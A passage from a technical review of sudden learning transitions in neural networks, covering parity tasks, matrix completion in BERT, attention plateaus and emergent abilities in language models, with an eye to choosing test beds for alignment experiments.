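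Leon also summarises earlier work by Merrill and colleagues that points to another difficulty with the grokking version. Before the jump, much of the network helps memorise the training set. Around the jump, a few neurons grow rapidly while most of the others decay and stop mattering. A second behaviour that relied on the decaying neurons might disappear with them. That would be useful to know in a study of grokking. For a general test of sudden learning, fresh data seems preferable because it removes memorisation and with it the main need for weight decay.

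### Predicting whether a jump will happen

Theorists have begun to predict how much data a network needs before it can learn a parity. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. Each neuron in a network interacts with every other neuron, which makes the equations intractable. The theory replaces these interactions with a single average influence, then looks for a solution in which the neurons responding to that average also produce it.

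The training runs tested the theory on two-layer networks with 512 hidden units learning a (35, 4) parity. Each step used the whole data set, with weight decay and added random noise, and training continued until the distribution of weights had settled. The main measure was the correlation between the network's output and the true parity. In both the theory and the trained networks, this correlation was zero for small training sets and rose abruptly once the set passed a critical size, between 100 and 1,000 examples. A theory of infinitely wide networks, in which the hidden features stay fixed, predicts a smooth rise instead.

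The simple theory predicted roughly where learning starts but greatly underestimated how much the networks improved afterwards, because it treats all neurons alike. In the trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons became strongly correlated with the parity, and these had much larger weights at the four hidden positions than elsewhere. A neuron that starts slightly better aligned receives larger updates, and as it reduces the error, the other neurons have less error left to learn from. Göring and colleagues imitated this feedback by adding to the theory a separate, learned typical weight size for each input position. The revised theory closely matched the measured boundary between success and failure across a range of training-set sizes and noise levels. It also reproduced a region in which moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed.

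This transition appears in the final state of training as the data set grows, not during a single run. The theory can help an experimenter choose a training set large enough for the network to learn, but it does not predict when the network will jump. It is consistent with Edelman and colleagues' conclusion that a few specialised neurons do most of the computation. This makes it more likely that a second behaviour spread across the whole layer would share few weights with the new capability.

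### Learning that reverses

Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, reports that some transformers learned a parity task, lost the ability under continued training, and in many cases recovered it. Most accounts of a sudden learning transition assume that the new capability stays.

In this task, the network reads a string of bits and must output the parity of the first bit, of the first two, of the first three, and so on. Unlike hidden sparse parity, the task has no irrelevant positions to rule out for the longest output, and the shorter parities could help the network learn the longer ones, much like the terms of a staircase function. Ma trained eight-layer transformers with about 27,000 weights on fixed training sets and counted a run as successful if, at some point within 120 epochs, it got every position right on at least 80 per cent of new strings.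 Half the runs succeeded with about 1,100 training examples for strings of length 12, 2,600 for length 16 and 9,300 for length 20.

Some runs that had learned the rule later began to make errors, first on the longest parities and then on progressively shorter ones. The networks still gave their wrong answers with high confidence, and different runs on the same training set gave different wrong answers. Ma calls this behaviour glass-like, by analogy with materials whose atoms freeze into one of many disordered arrangements, but does not claim that it is a true physical phase.

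Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can cause late instability, so the optimiser may contribute to the reversals. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a convolutional network trained with the same optimiser settings learned from only about 350 examples and stayed accurate. Nobody has shown that hidden sparse parity produces the same reversals, and Barak and colleagues' main experiments would not have detected them because they stopped once a network had succeeded. Experimenters should therefore train a transformer host alone, well past its jump, before adding a second behaviour. If the host's accuracy on parity rises and falls, a later loss of the second behaviour may have the same cause.

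## Training runs on matrix completion and interventions on attention

Researchers use the name "matrix completion" for two different experiments. In the first, a linear network learns a single matrix. The product of its weight matrices is its estimate of the full matrix, and training fits that estimate to the visible entries. Jacot and colleagues' run with three plateaus was of this kind. In the second, a transformer is given a new incomplete matrix each time and predicts the missing entries, so its weights have to encode a method that works for any low-rank matrix. Only the second is a separate candidate test bed, since the first is one of many tasks for a linear network.

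### Before and after the jump

In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained BERT, a transformer designed to fill in missing words in text, on 7-by-7 matrices of rank 2. To make each matrix, they filled two 7-by-2 tables, U and V, with random numbers between −1 and 1 and computed X = UVᵀ. They then hid each entry with probability 0.3, which leaves about 34 of the 49 visible. A rank-2 matrix of this size contains only 24 independent numbers, so the visible entries are usually enough to work out the rest.

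The matrix entries were given to BERT as tokens, as words would be. Each value between −10 and 10, rounded to two decimals, had its own token, so the network had to learn that 0.44 is close to 0.45. All hidden entries shared one special token. The network had four layers with eight attention heads each. It trained for 50,000 steps on 256 new matrices per step, using Adam with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The loss was the mean squared error over all 49 entries, including the visible ones.

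The loss stayed on a plateau until about step 15,000, then fell steeply and ended near 0.004. During the plateau, the network had learned to copy the visible entries almost perfectly, but its error on hidden entries was 0.224. Answering 0 for every hidden entry would give about the same error, because each entry of X is the sum of two products of random numbers and has an average square of 2/9, or 0.222.

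Gopalani and colleagues checked this by replacing the special token with the token for 0.44 or for −0.24. The network then output that value at those positions, even for random matrices with no low-rank structure.

They also altered the network itself, before and after the jump. In one test, they made every head pay equal attention to all 49 entries, which removes any attention pattern the heads have learned. In another, they shuffled the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the matrix.

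| Network | Change | Error on visible entries | Error on hidden entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | None | 0.0003 | 0.224 |
| Step 4,000 | Equal attention | 0.0003 | 0.224 |
| Step 4,000 | Attention weights from the finished network | 0.005 | 0.225 |
| Step 50,000 | None | 0.0001 | 0.013 |
| Step 50,000 | Equal attention | 0.004 | 0.218 |
| Step 50,000 | Shuffled positions | 0.0002 | 0.569 |

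Attention contributes nothing before the jump. Removing it afterwards returns the error on hidden entries to its plateau level, although copying still works fairly well. The final attention weights did not help the early network, so other parts must also have changed before the network could complete a matrix.

A more careful test avoids the risk that equal attention simply disrupts the later layers. Gopalani and colleagues fed the trained network −X but replaced its attention outputs with those it had produced for X. The network then gave the values of X at the hidden entries, with an error of only 0.014. The attention layers therefore carry the information that determines those answers.

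The network learns to copy early and keeps this ability through the jump. This is mildly encouraging if we want trained behaviours to survive such transitions, but training rewards copying at every step, so we would expect it to persist. A harder test would use a behaviour that training no longer rewards.

### What the attention heads do

In the trained network, many heads have a recognisable attention pattern. When the network processes an entry, some heads attend to other entries in the same row, some attend to entries in the same column, and some in the last layer attend to the entry itself. These patterns are averages over many arrangements of gaps. When Gopalani and colleagues held the gaps fixed, they found more specialised behaviour. Several heads skip rows with many gaps, or attend only to the one visible entry in them. Three heads attend to whichever column has the longest unbroken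 run of visible entries.

They then disabled each group by making its heads attend equally to all positions. The starting errors differ slightly because each test used a new sample of matrices.

| Group of heads | Number of heads | Hidden-entry error, intact | Hidden-entry error, group disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to visible entries and ignore gaps | 9 | 0.014 | 0.189 |
| First-layer heads with a nearly fixed pattern | 6 | 0.016 | 0.104 |
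| Attend to the longest visible column | 3 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Attend mostly to the entry itself | 2 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Active mainly in rows with gaps | 3 | 0.012 | 0.025 |

Because the groups differ in size, the table does not rank individual heads by importance, but it does show that matrix completion uses heads across much of the network. A second behaviour trained into the same network would therefore probably share heads with the new capability, as an alignment experiment requires. Some heads in the later layers had no clear pattern in the averaged maps, and disabling five of them raised the error only from 0.014 to 0.016. A behaviour stored mainly in such heads might survive just because matrix completion barely uses them.

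### The missing algorithm

Attention patterns alone don't show what the network computes. The obvious guess was nuclear norm minimisation, a standard method for completing matrices. Ideally, one would find the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with the visible entries, but rank is not convex and so is difficult to minimise. The standard method instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is convex.

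BERT's method differs from the standard one, since its completions had larger nuclear norms and smaller errors. Gopalani and colleagues also tried a version of the standard method that tolerates small mismatches at the visible entries. At the best of five settings, its error on hidden entries was 0.040, about three times BERT's. The comparison favored BERT, which had trained on millions of matrices from the same distribution, while the standard method assumes only that the rank is low. When the test matrices had a different rank or number of rows from those in training, the two methods had similar errors. Changing the number of columns increased BERT's error more, because its positional embeddings depend on the column.

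The researchers also looked for intermediate results using linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to predict a quantity from the network's internal states. In a 12-layer version of the network, probes recovered the visible entries in each row well from the third and fourth layers, and recovered the correct values of the hidden entries more accurately from layer to layer. The probe for the matrix's leading singular vector failed, with predictions hardly closer to the true vector than a random direction would be.

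The failure is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use singular vectors. A singular vector is defined only up to its sign, so the vector and its negative are equally correct for the same matrix. A linear formula fitted across many matrices can do badly just because the sign varies between them.

### Rank, size and a different kind of transformer

Higher rank delayed the jump and raised the final error. With 10-by-10 matrices and a 12-layer network, the final loss was roughly 0.00002 for rank 1, 0.0002 for rank 2 and 0.002 for rank 3. At rank 4 the network failed to reach a low error. This may be partly because the visible entries provide little spare information. A rank-4 matrix of that size has 64 independent numbers, and if 30 per cent of the entries are hidden, about 70 remain visible.

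Increasing the network's size had less effect once it was large enough. Internal vectors of 64 numbers were too small for accurate completion, and vectors of 128 still gave worse results than larger ones. Going from four layers to six made the jump happen earlier, but going to eight or twelve made little further difference. A 12-layer network with a single attention head per layer did as well as the original. Experimenters therefore have some freedom to enlarge the network to make room for a second behaviour.

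Gopalani and colleagues also trained a small GPT, a transformer that generates its output one token at a time and cannot attend to later tokens, to read an incomplete matrix and write out the full one. Its loss dropped suddenly too, but at the drop it learned to copy the visible entries, and it never predicted the missing entries as well as BERT did. BERT can copy without attention because it outputs each entry at the position where it reads that entry, but GPT has to attend to the right place in the input, and its first-layer heads learned to do so during the drop. In both networks, the sudden improvement came when the attention heads learned to attend to the relevant entries.

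### Which parts keep the network waiting

To see which component causes the delay, Gopalani and colleagues gave one type of component in the trained network new random weights, then trained only that component while freezing the rest at their final values.

The token embeddings, which represent the numbers, learned without a plateau. So did the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention has combined them. The attention layers had a plateau and then a sudden drop in loss, which came earlier than in ordinary training. The positional embeddings took by far the longest. Their loss dropped just before step 40,000, compared with about step 15,000 when the whole network trains together. One likely reason is that the frozen heads work with only one arrangement of positions, whereas in ordinary training the heads and the positional embeddings can adapt to each other.

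The order in which these parts form during an ordinary run is consistent with this explanation. The token embeddings become arranged by sign and size well before the jump, which is a kind of hidden progress. But the network already has to tell numbers apart to copy them, so this arrangement can form without any progress towards completing matrices. Positions in the same column begin to cluster only after the jump, in the snapshots from step 20,000 onwards.

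Neither change would make a good progress measure, because one finishes too early and the other starts too late. Gopalani and Hu's attention measure cannot be used unchanged here because the best attention map depends on where the gaps are. An experimenter could track how much attention each head gives to its own row or column, but would first have to check in trial runs that this attention rises before the loss falls.

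### Why small transformers stall

Gopalani and Hu studied the plateau in simpler tasks, mainly their task of summing neighbouring numbers, for which they used a network with a single head and linear attention. That network copied the first number early in training, and networks trained on other tasks showed similar early behaviour. A network learning to add two four-digit numbers first got the leading digit of the answer right, which is always 0 or 1. A network learning to rearrange a list first produced the right items in the wrong order.

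During the plateau, the outputs were also repetitive. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs identical to the next one rose to about 0.8. The internal vectors behind those outputs became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors pointed in different directions before the attention layer and were almost aligned after it.

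The repetition did not come from the training data. In a task whose correct outputs never contain the same token twice in a row, the network still used only a few different tokens during the plateau, and its internal vectors became similar. Repetition seems easy to learn by gradient descent. When the correct answer was the first input repeated sixteen times, the loss had no visible plateau.

In the most useful experiments, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the network's attention to the correct positions by a constant c from a chosen training step onwards. With c = 10 from the start, the network learned sooner and the similarity between its internal vectors peaked at about 0.6. When they switched the multiplier on at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped immediately. With c = 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau and the repetition both lasted longer.

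They also supplied parts of the finished solution in advance. With the final embeddings and attention weights in place, the rest of the network learned quickly and without a clear plateau. Supplying the final feed-forward layer or the final embeddings without the attention weights made little difference, and training still stalled while the network learned attention. These results complement the freezing test on BERT.

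In an alignment experiment, the multiplier can delay the jump without changing the task, the data or the starting weights. The control is imperfect because a network with c = 0.2 computes a slightly different function from one with c = 1. The experimenter must also know the correct positions to use it.

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same symptoms in language models whose developers had published snapshots from early in training. They gave 100 school science questions to four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and had each model generate eight tokens per question. Before training, the average similarity between internal vectors was 0.4 to 0.65. Within a few steps it rose above 0.9, and many answers were a single token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

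Large models evidently pass through a similar state, but the cause may be different. A language model that has learned only which words are common will make nearly the same prediction everywhere, whatever its attention layers do. The check did not change attention in a language model, so it cannot be used to tell these explanations apart.

### The softmax explanation

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention takes so long to learn. One proposed cause is softmax, the function that most transformers use to turn a head's raw scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. If a position has attention weight a, that weight changes with the position's score at a rate of a(1 − a), which is at most 0.25. When attention is spread evenly over 49 entries, the rate is only 0.02, so the gradient that would move attention to the right place is weak.

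Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* with a two-step puzzle. Each image contained two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. If the digits matched, the network had to classify the clothing at the top right, and otherwise the clothing at the bottom left. Training rewarded only the final answer. An image transformer soon learned to recognise clothing but chose between the two pictures without comparing the digits, so its accuracy was around 50 per cent. It stayed there for a long time and then, in seven of ten runs, suddenly learned to compare the digits.

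Probes showed that the stalled network had recognised both digits but had not combined them. The gradients for its query and key weights, which determine which positions a head attends to, were three to ten times smaller than those for its value weights, which determine what the head passes on. Most of the gradient also came from the clothing, so training improved the recognition of clothes instead of moving attention to the digits.

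The researchers then changed the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. A lower temperature increases the differences between scores and makes attention more concentrated. They also tried NormSoftmax, an existing method that divides the scores by their measured spread whenever that spread is small.

| Training method | Runs that jumped | Average epoch of the jump |
|---|---|---|
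| Temperature 40 | 3 of 10 | 175 |
| Temperature 8 (the default) | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Temperature 8, gradients rescaled to equal size | 10 of 10 | 119 |
| Temperature 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |

The averages include only the runs that jumped, so the early figure for temperature 40 describes just three runs. Rescaling the gradients helped with this puzzle, but not with a harder version in which the digits and clothes could swap places. On that version, rescaling failed in all four runs, while NormSoftmax succeeded in three of four. Small gradients for queries and keys are therefore only part of the problem. The region of the image that the gradient comes from also matters, and rescaling does not change that.

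NormSoftmax also made a sudden improvement happen earlier when Hoffmann and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on Wikipedia. This makes adjusting the attention temperature a promising way to change when a jump happens in a host, since it doesn't require knowing the correct attention map. However, it affects every head, including any that a second behaviour uses.

Softmax cannot be the whole explanation, because Gopalani and Hu still saw a plateau with linear attention, which has no softmax. The plateau was longer in their softmax version, so softmax apparently adds to a delay that exists without it. Gopalani and colleagues also object that a method for shortening the plateau does not explain why the drop at the end is so steep.

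### Attention and the rest of the network wait for each other

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory that explains both the wait before the transition and its steepness. Its simplest task gives the network a sequence of T random vectors, each containing d numbers. The correct output is a fixed linear function of the last vector alone. The network has one attention score per position and one weight matrix, and it has to learn both to attend to the last vector and which linear function to apply to it.

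Two quantities describe its progress. One, w, measures how far the weight matrix has moved towards the correct one. The other, Δa, is the lead of the last position's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and attention is evenly spread, so the last vector receives a share of 1/T. Near the start, the equations are

dw/dt = (1 + Δa)/(T√d) and dΔa/dt = w/(T√d).

Attention doesn't change at first, because attending to the right vector doesn't reduce the loss while w is zero. The weight matrix does improve, but slowly, because the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of its input. The solution is w = sinh(t/(T√d)) and Δa = cosh(t/(T√d)) − 1. Early on, w therefore grows in proportion to time and Δa in proportion to time squared, so attention lags behind. Once both have grown, each accelerates the other, much like the two layers of a linear network.

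In simulations of this model, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to T√d, so doubling the length of the sequence or quadrupling the size of the vectors doubles the length of the plateau.

The full equations also account for the lopsided results of the freezing experiments. Let α be the share of attention on the last vector. If attention is already correct, so that α = 1, the equation for w becomes

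dw/dt = (√d − w)/d.

As in a one-layer linear network, there is then no plateau. If the weight matrix is already correct and attention is not, the equations reduce, while α is small, to

dα/dt ≈ α², which gives α ≈ 1/(T − t).

Attention shows the same explosive growth as sparse parity with three hidden positions, so most of its increase comes at the very end. Fully trained feed-forward layers therefore shorten the wait in this model but do not remove it. BERT and the summing network are more complicated, but both showed the same asymmetry.

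The softmax account fits this theory because the factor a(1 − a) causes part of the slow start. Linear attention has a separate source of delay. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, it multiplies query and key weights, which makes heads learn one at a time.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant vector appears B times in a sequence, the plateau is B times shorter. Repetition across examples also helps. If one particular vector takes the relevant position with probability p, the plateau is shorter by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about four for d = 64 and p = 0.5. The network learns the repeated case quickly, which draws its attention to the right position and makes the other cases easier to learn. An experimenter could use repetition to make a jump happen earlier without changing the rule to be learned.

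The exact formula does not transfer to ordinary transformers. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam on a more realistic version of the task, the wait grew as T^0.80 · d^1.29. In a recall task, where the network reads pairs of tokens and must then give the partner of one of them, the wait grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times longer. The researchers suspect that this exponent is so large because two attention layers must learn together. Repetition made the network learn the recall task up to four times faster, but too much repetition taught it shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner.

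Zucchet and colleagues did not study matrix completion, but their theory suggests that training on larger matrices should have longer plateaus, because each useful entry starts with a smaller share of attention. However, a hidden entry depends on many visible entries rather than one, and which of them are most useful depends on which entries are hidden. So trial runs are still needed to find when BERT's jump occurs.

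### How far later work identifies the algorithm

The clearest account of how a transformer completes a matrix comes from a simpler network, the linear transformer. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) divided each matrix into four blocks, with A and C on top and B and D below, and hid all of D. If A has the same rank as the full matrix, the other three blocks determine D exactly. For example, if the top row is (2, 5) and the bottom row is (6, ?), a rank of 1 means the bottom row is three times the top row, so the missing entry is 15.

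Their transformer had linear attention and no feed-forward layers. A single head per layer turned out to be enough, and its weights were so regular that three numbers per layer nearly described them. This made it possible to write down what each layer does. It first computes a table of coefficients,

K = γρAᵀC,

where ρ is one divided by the square of A's largest singular value and γ is a constant. The coefficients estimate how to build the columns of C from those of A. The layer subtracts AK from C, leaving only what it has not yet explained, and adds BK to its estimate of D, apart from a difference in sign convention. Whatever combination of columns explains the top right of the matrix should also give the bottom right.

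The same layer also changes A and B:

A ← A − ηρAAᵀA and B ← B − ηρBAᵀA,

where η is another constant. This shrinks large singular values of A more than small ones. With η = 1/3, a ratio of 10 between the largest and smallest falls to about 6.7 in one step. As the singular values even out, the next layer's coefficients become more accurate. The procedure resembles the Newton–Schulz method, a classical way of inverting matrices, and Lutz and colleagues prove that the number of steps it needs grows only with the logarithm of the original ratio. The rule also closely reproduced the values inside the trained network at every layer.

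BERT probably cannot use this rule unchanged, because the rule needs one complete block A that works for every missing entry. The missing entries in BERT's input are scattered, and different ones need different sets of rows and columns. That may be why so many of its heads mainly find visible entries. BERT also has softmax and feed-forward layers, and it takes tokens instead of numbers as input. Its row and column heads could be collecting the information needed for a similar calculation, but nobody has extracted such a rule from its weights.

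*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes MatrixFormer, a much larger model with 78 million weights, trained on more than a million artificial matrices. It alternates between attention along rows and attention along columns, and has extra tokens that can collect information about each row and column. A linear probe on these tokens recovered the rows of U, the hidden factors from which a matrix was made. When the rank was 1/64 of the matrix's size and 60 per cent of the entries were missing, the probe explained 99 per cent of the variation in the factors. This fell to 86 per cent when the rank was 1/16 of the matrix's size.

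This probe may have succeeded where BERT's failed because the tests were different. Saha and colleagues fitted a new probe for every matrix, using most of its rows and testing on the others, so the model could represent the factors differently each time. The BERT probe had to use the same formula for all matrices. A 7-by-7 matrix has too few rows to fit and test its own probe, and its rank is 2/7 of its size, far above the ratios at which MatrixFormer did well. BERT may therefore contain factors that its probe could not find.

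Saha and colleagues did not extract an update rule from MatrixFormer or study a jump in its training. They also trained it in stages with changing data, which would make a jump harder to study. The block-completion network is the better starting point for an experimenter who wants a transformer with a known algorithm. However, Lutz and colleagues analysed only the finished network, so the experimenter would first need to find out whether it learns that algorithm suddenly.

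## Whether the same jumps appear in language models

Language models also learn some things suddenly, which makes experiments on small networks more relevant to them. Their average training loss usually falls smoothly, but researchers have found sudden changes that it doesn't show, and in one well-studied case the loss itself changes suddenly. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but fine-tuning a model towards misaligned behaviour can also produce jumps.

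### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on its usual task of filling in hidden words, using Wikipedia and a large collection of books. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, at a similar point in each of three runs.

They followed two other quantities through the drop. The first was attention between grammatically connected words. In "builds ugly nests", "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". For each type of relation, they picked the attention head that tracked it best and counted how often that head attended most strongly to the right word. The second was the score on a test with 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

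Attention to grammatical neighbours rose sharply at the start of the loss drop and then levelled off. Grammar scores jumped slightly later, while the loss was still falling. On a few types of grammatical test, performance got worse when the attention pattern appeared. Chen and colleagues do not explain the decline, but it is a small natural example of a jump that harms an ability the model already had.

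The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attention pattern makes the grammatical ability possible. Across 25 fully trained BERT models with different random seeds, the strength of the pattern had no relation to grammar scores or loss. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. The table gives averages over three runs at step 100,000.

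| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | Score on other language tasks, after fine-tuning | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Permanent suppression removed both the jump in attention and the jump in grammar. The model still scored 0.67 on grammar, where guessing would give 0.5, so it learned part of the ability in some other way. Encouragement improved the loss early in training but made the final model much worse.

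The suppressed model had its own jump at around 6,000 steps, when it apparently learned to use more distant words. Brief suppression brought the later jump in attention forward and made it larger. It also slightly lowered the loss at step 100,000, though this advantage faded with longer training. After long suppression, the jump in attention never happened. Models did worst when Chen and colleagues switched off the penalty in the middle of the 6,000-step jump. This is a reason to leave the training settings alone during a jump in an alignment experiment, because changing them could do the damage that the experiment is meant to detect.

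The sequence is much like the one in matrix completion, where the network can fill in missing entries only after its attention heads have found the relevant positions. It comes much later in training than the repetitive phase in Pythia and OLMo, so the two are probably separate events. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the abruptness might disappear with a better architecture and better optimiser settings.

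*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), a smaller study, gives weaker evidence. It used a transformer with 3.6 million weights, trained with five random seeds to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the model's correctly spelled words began to climb from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. The loss curve stayed smooth throughout.

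Hong and Hong argue that several measures changing together point to a real reorganisation. However, all these measures depend on classing words as correct or incorrect, and a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. By default, the model also output the most likely character each time, so a tiny change in probabilities could change the text abruptly. Gradual learning could therefore produce much of this pattern.

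### How many jumps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many small jumps. They suppose that a model learns separate skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks, so the loss jumps when it learns a new one. It learns the most useful skills first, and the kth most useful skill matters for a share of the data that follows a power law, proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Once the model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove is the sum of the remaining shares, which is proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.4, halving this remaining loss takes about 5.7 times as many skills.

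"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" used multitask sparse parity to test whether many sudden jumps can average into a smooth loss curve. The network receives 100 task bits and 500 control bits, and exactly one control bit is on. That bit determines which three task bits the network must compute the parity of, so it has to learn 500 different parities, some of which appear far more often than others. The loss on each parity stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly.

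In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured the effect of averaging. Their version, hierarchical sparse parity, arranges the tasks in trees and gives each task its own small set of hidden positions. The answer to a root task is the parity of the bits at its positions. Every other task combines its own parity with the answer to the task above it, using the logical operation NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network receives only the input bits, a label for the task and the right answer.

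A version with no hierarchy had 64 tasks with two hidden positions each, and the rth most common task appeared with frequency proportional to 1/r. In one run of a network with two hidden layers, the average loss, weighted by how common each task was, took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task. This ratio depends on the design. A batch of 512 examples contained about 108 from the most common task and fewer than two from the rarest, which spread the jumps widely. More equal frequencies would presumably bring them closer together.

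The model generally learned common tasks earlier. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and its learning time was −0.80, and it was −0.77 and −0.71 with two other random seeds. Frequency is therefore a useful but rough predictor of when each jump will happen.

When tasks share components, a single task can have more than one jump. In another run, each of 32 tasks was the NAND of a private bit and a three-bit parity that it shared with other tasks. A network that has learned only the private bit has an average loss of half a bit, because the answer is always 1 when the private bit is 0 (no loss) and a coin flip when it is 1 (one bit of loss). One task's loss fell to almost exactly half a bit after the network learned the private bit, at about step 750, and stayed there for more than 10,000 steps until the network learned the shared parity.

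This network solved all 32 tasks at its best checkpoint but only 28 at the end of the run. Some larger networks in the same study also lost tasks and later recovered them. A researcher who uses one parity as the capability and another as the second behaviour would need to know how often networks lose tasks without any new jump.

These tasks show that jumps can add up to a smooth curve, but Michaud and colleagues built the separate skills into the data. For evidence from real text, they compared seven Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. Under their hypothesis, predicting most tokens takes several skills, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. The curves also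 compare finished models rather than tracking one model as it learns.

Minniti and colleagues tested the all-or-nothing assumption within a single training run. Their transformer learned to turn numerals into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They described its learning as a set of components that each example either uses or does not. This description accounted for 45 to 53 per cent of the variation in how much each training step helped each prediction, compared with 75 to 79 per cent for a description with the same number of components but without that restriction. Part of the gap arises because the restricted description cannot represent training steps that make a prediction worse. Still, discrete skills seem to be a useful approximation that leaves out a good deal, even on a task with very regular rules.

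### The metric objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularised the idea that larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack and that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score the answers creates most of these jumps.

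Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole number is right is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but a benchmark that gives no partial credit shows very little progress until p is high. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets showed that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing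 scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable score.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the formula used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps can miss obvious ones. For example, scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent for four successively larger models fall below the cut-off. The survey also lists tasks that still show a jump under a different metric, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols.

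In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their benchmark scores against pretraining loss. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also checked the probability the models gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, and found the same threshold. This is good evidence that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a threshold, but weaker evidence that they appear suddenly, because scores climbed gradually after that point.

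The objection does not apply to the three small candidates. In each of them the training loss itself falls abruptly during a single run, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Each entry that gets closer to its true value lowers the squared error used in matrix completion, so this measure has no threshold that could turn steady improvement into a jump. The objection does not explain BERT's grammar jump either. The sharp rises remained when Chen and colleagues replaced both of their accuracy scores with continuous ones, and when they measured training time by how far the weights had moved.

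In language models, as in small networks, a jump is always a jump in some particular quantity. In the aligned linear network, a plot of only the logarithm of a/(s − a) would show a straight line with no jump. The outputs still change abruptly, and a developer would have to deal with them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests checking whether an apparent jump still appears when the metric, prompt or subset of data changes, and whether a mechanism explains it. Jumps in the small networks generally have a known mechanism, but jumps in language models rarely do, so researchers want methods that can find jumps before anyone knows the mechanism.

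### Splitting up the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for jumps that the average loss conceals. Their method, POLCA, has three steps:

1. At regular points in training, find the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply. Discard those along which the loss does not fall over the whole run.
2. For each example, estimate how much of the change in its loss came from movement along each direction. This is roughly the slope of the example's loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved, with a correction for curvature.
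3. Group the examples whose losses change at the same time along the same direction.

The main test used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Sorting examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. In the best group, only 51 per cent of the examples involved a carry. The figure was 79 per cent for the best group from an older method that follows individual weights, and 97 per cent for the best group from POLCA.

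Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied it to a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions, and 22 of these had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. For instance, one group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

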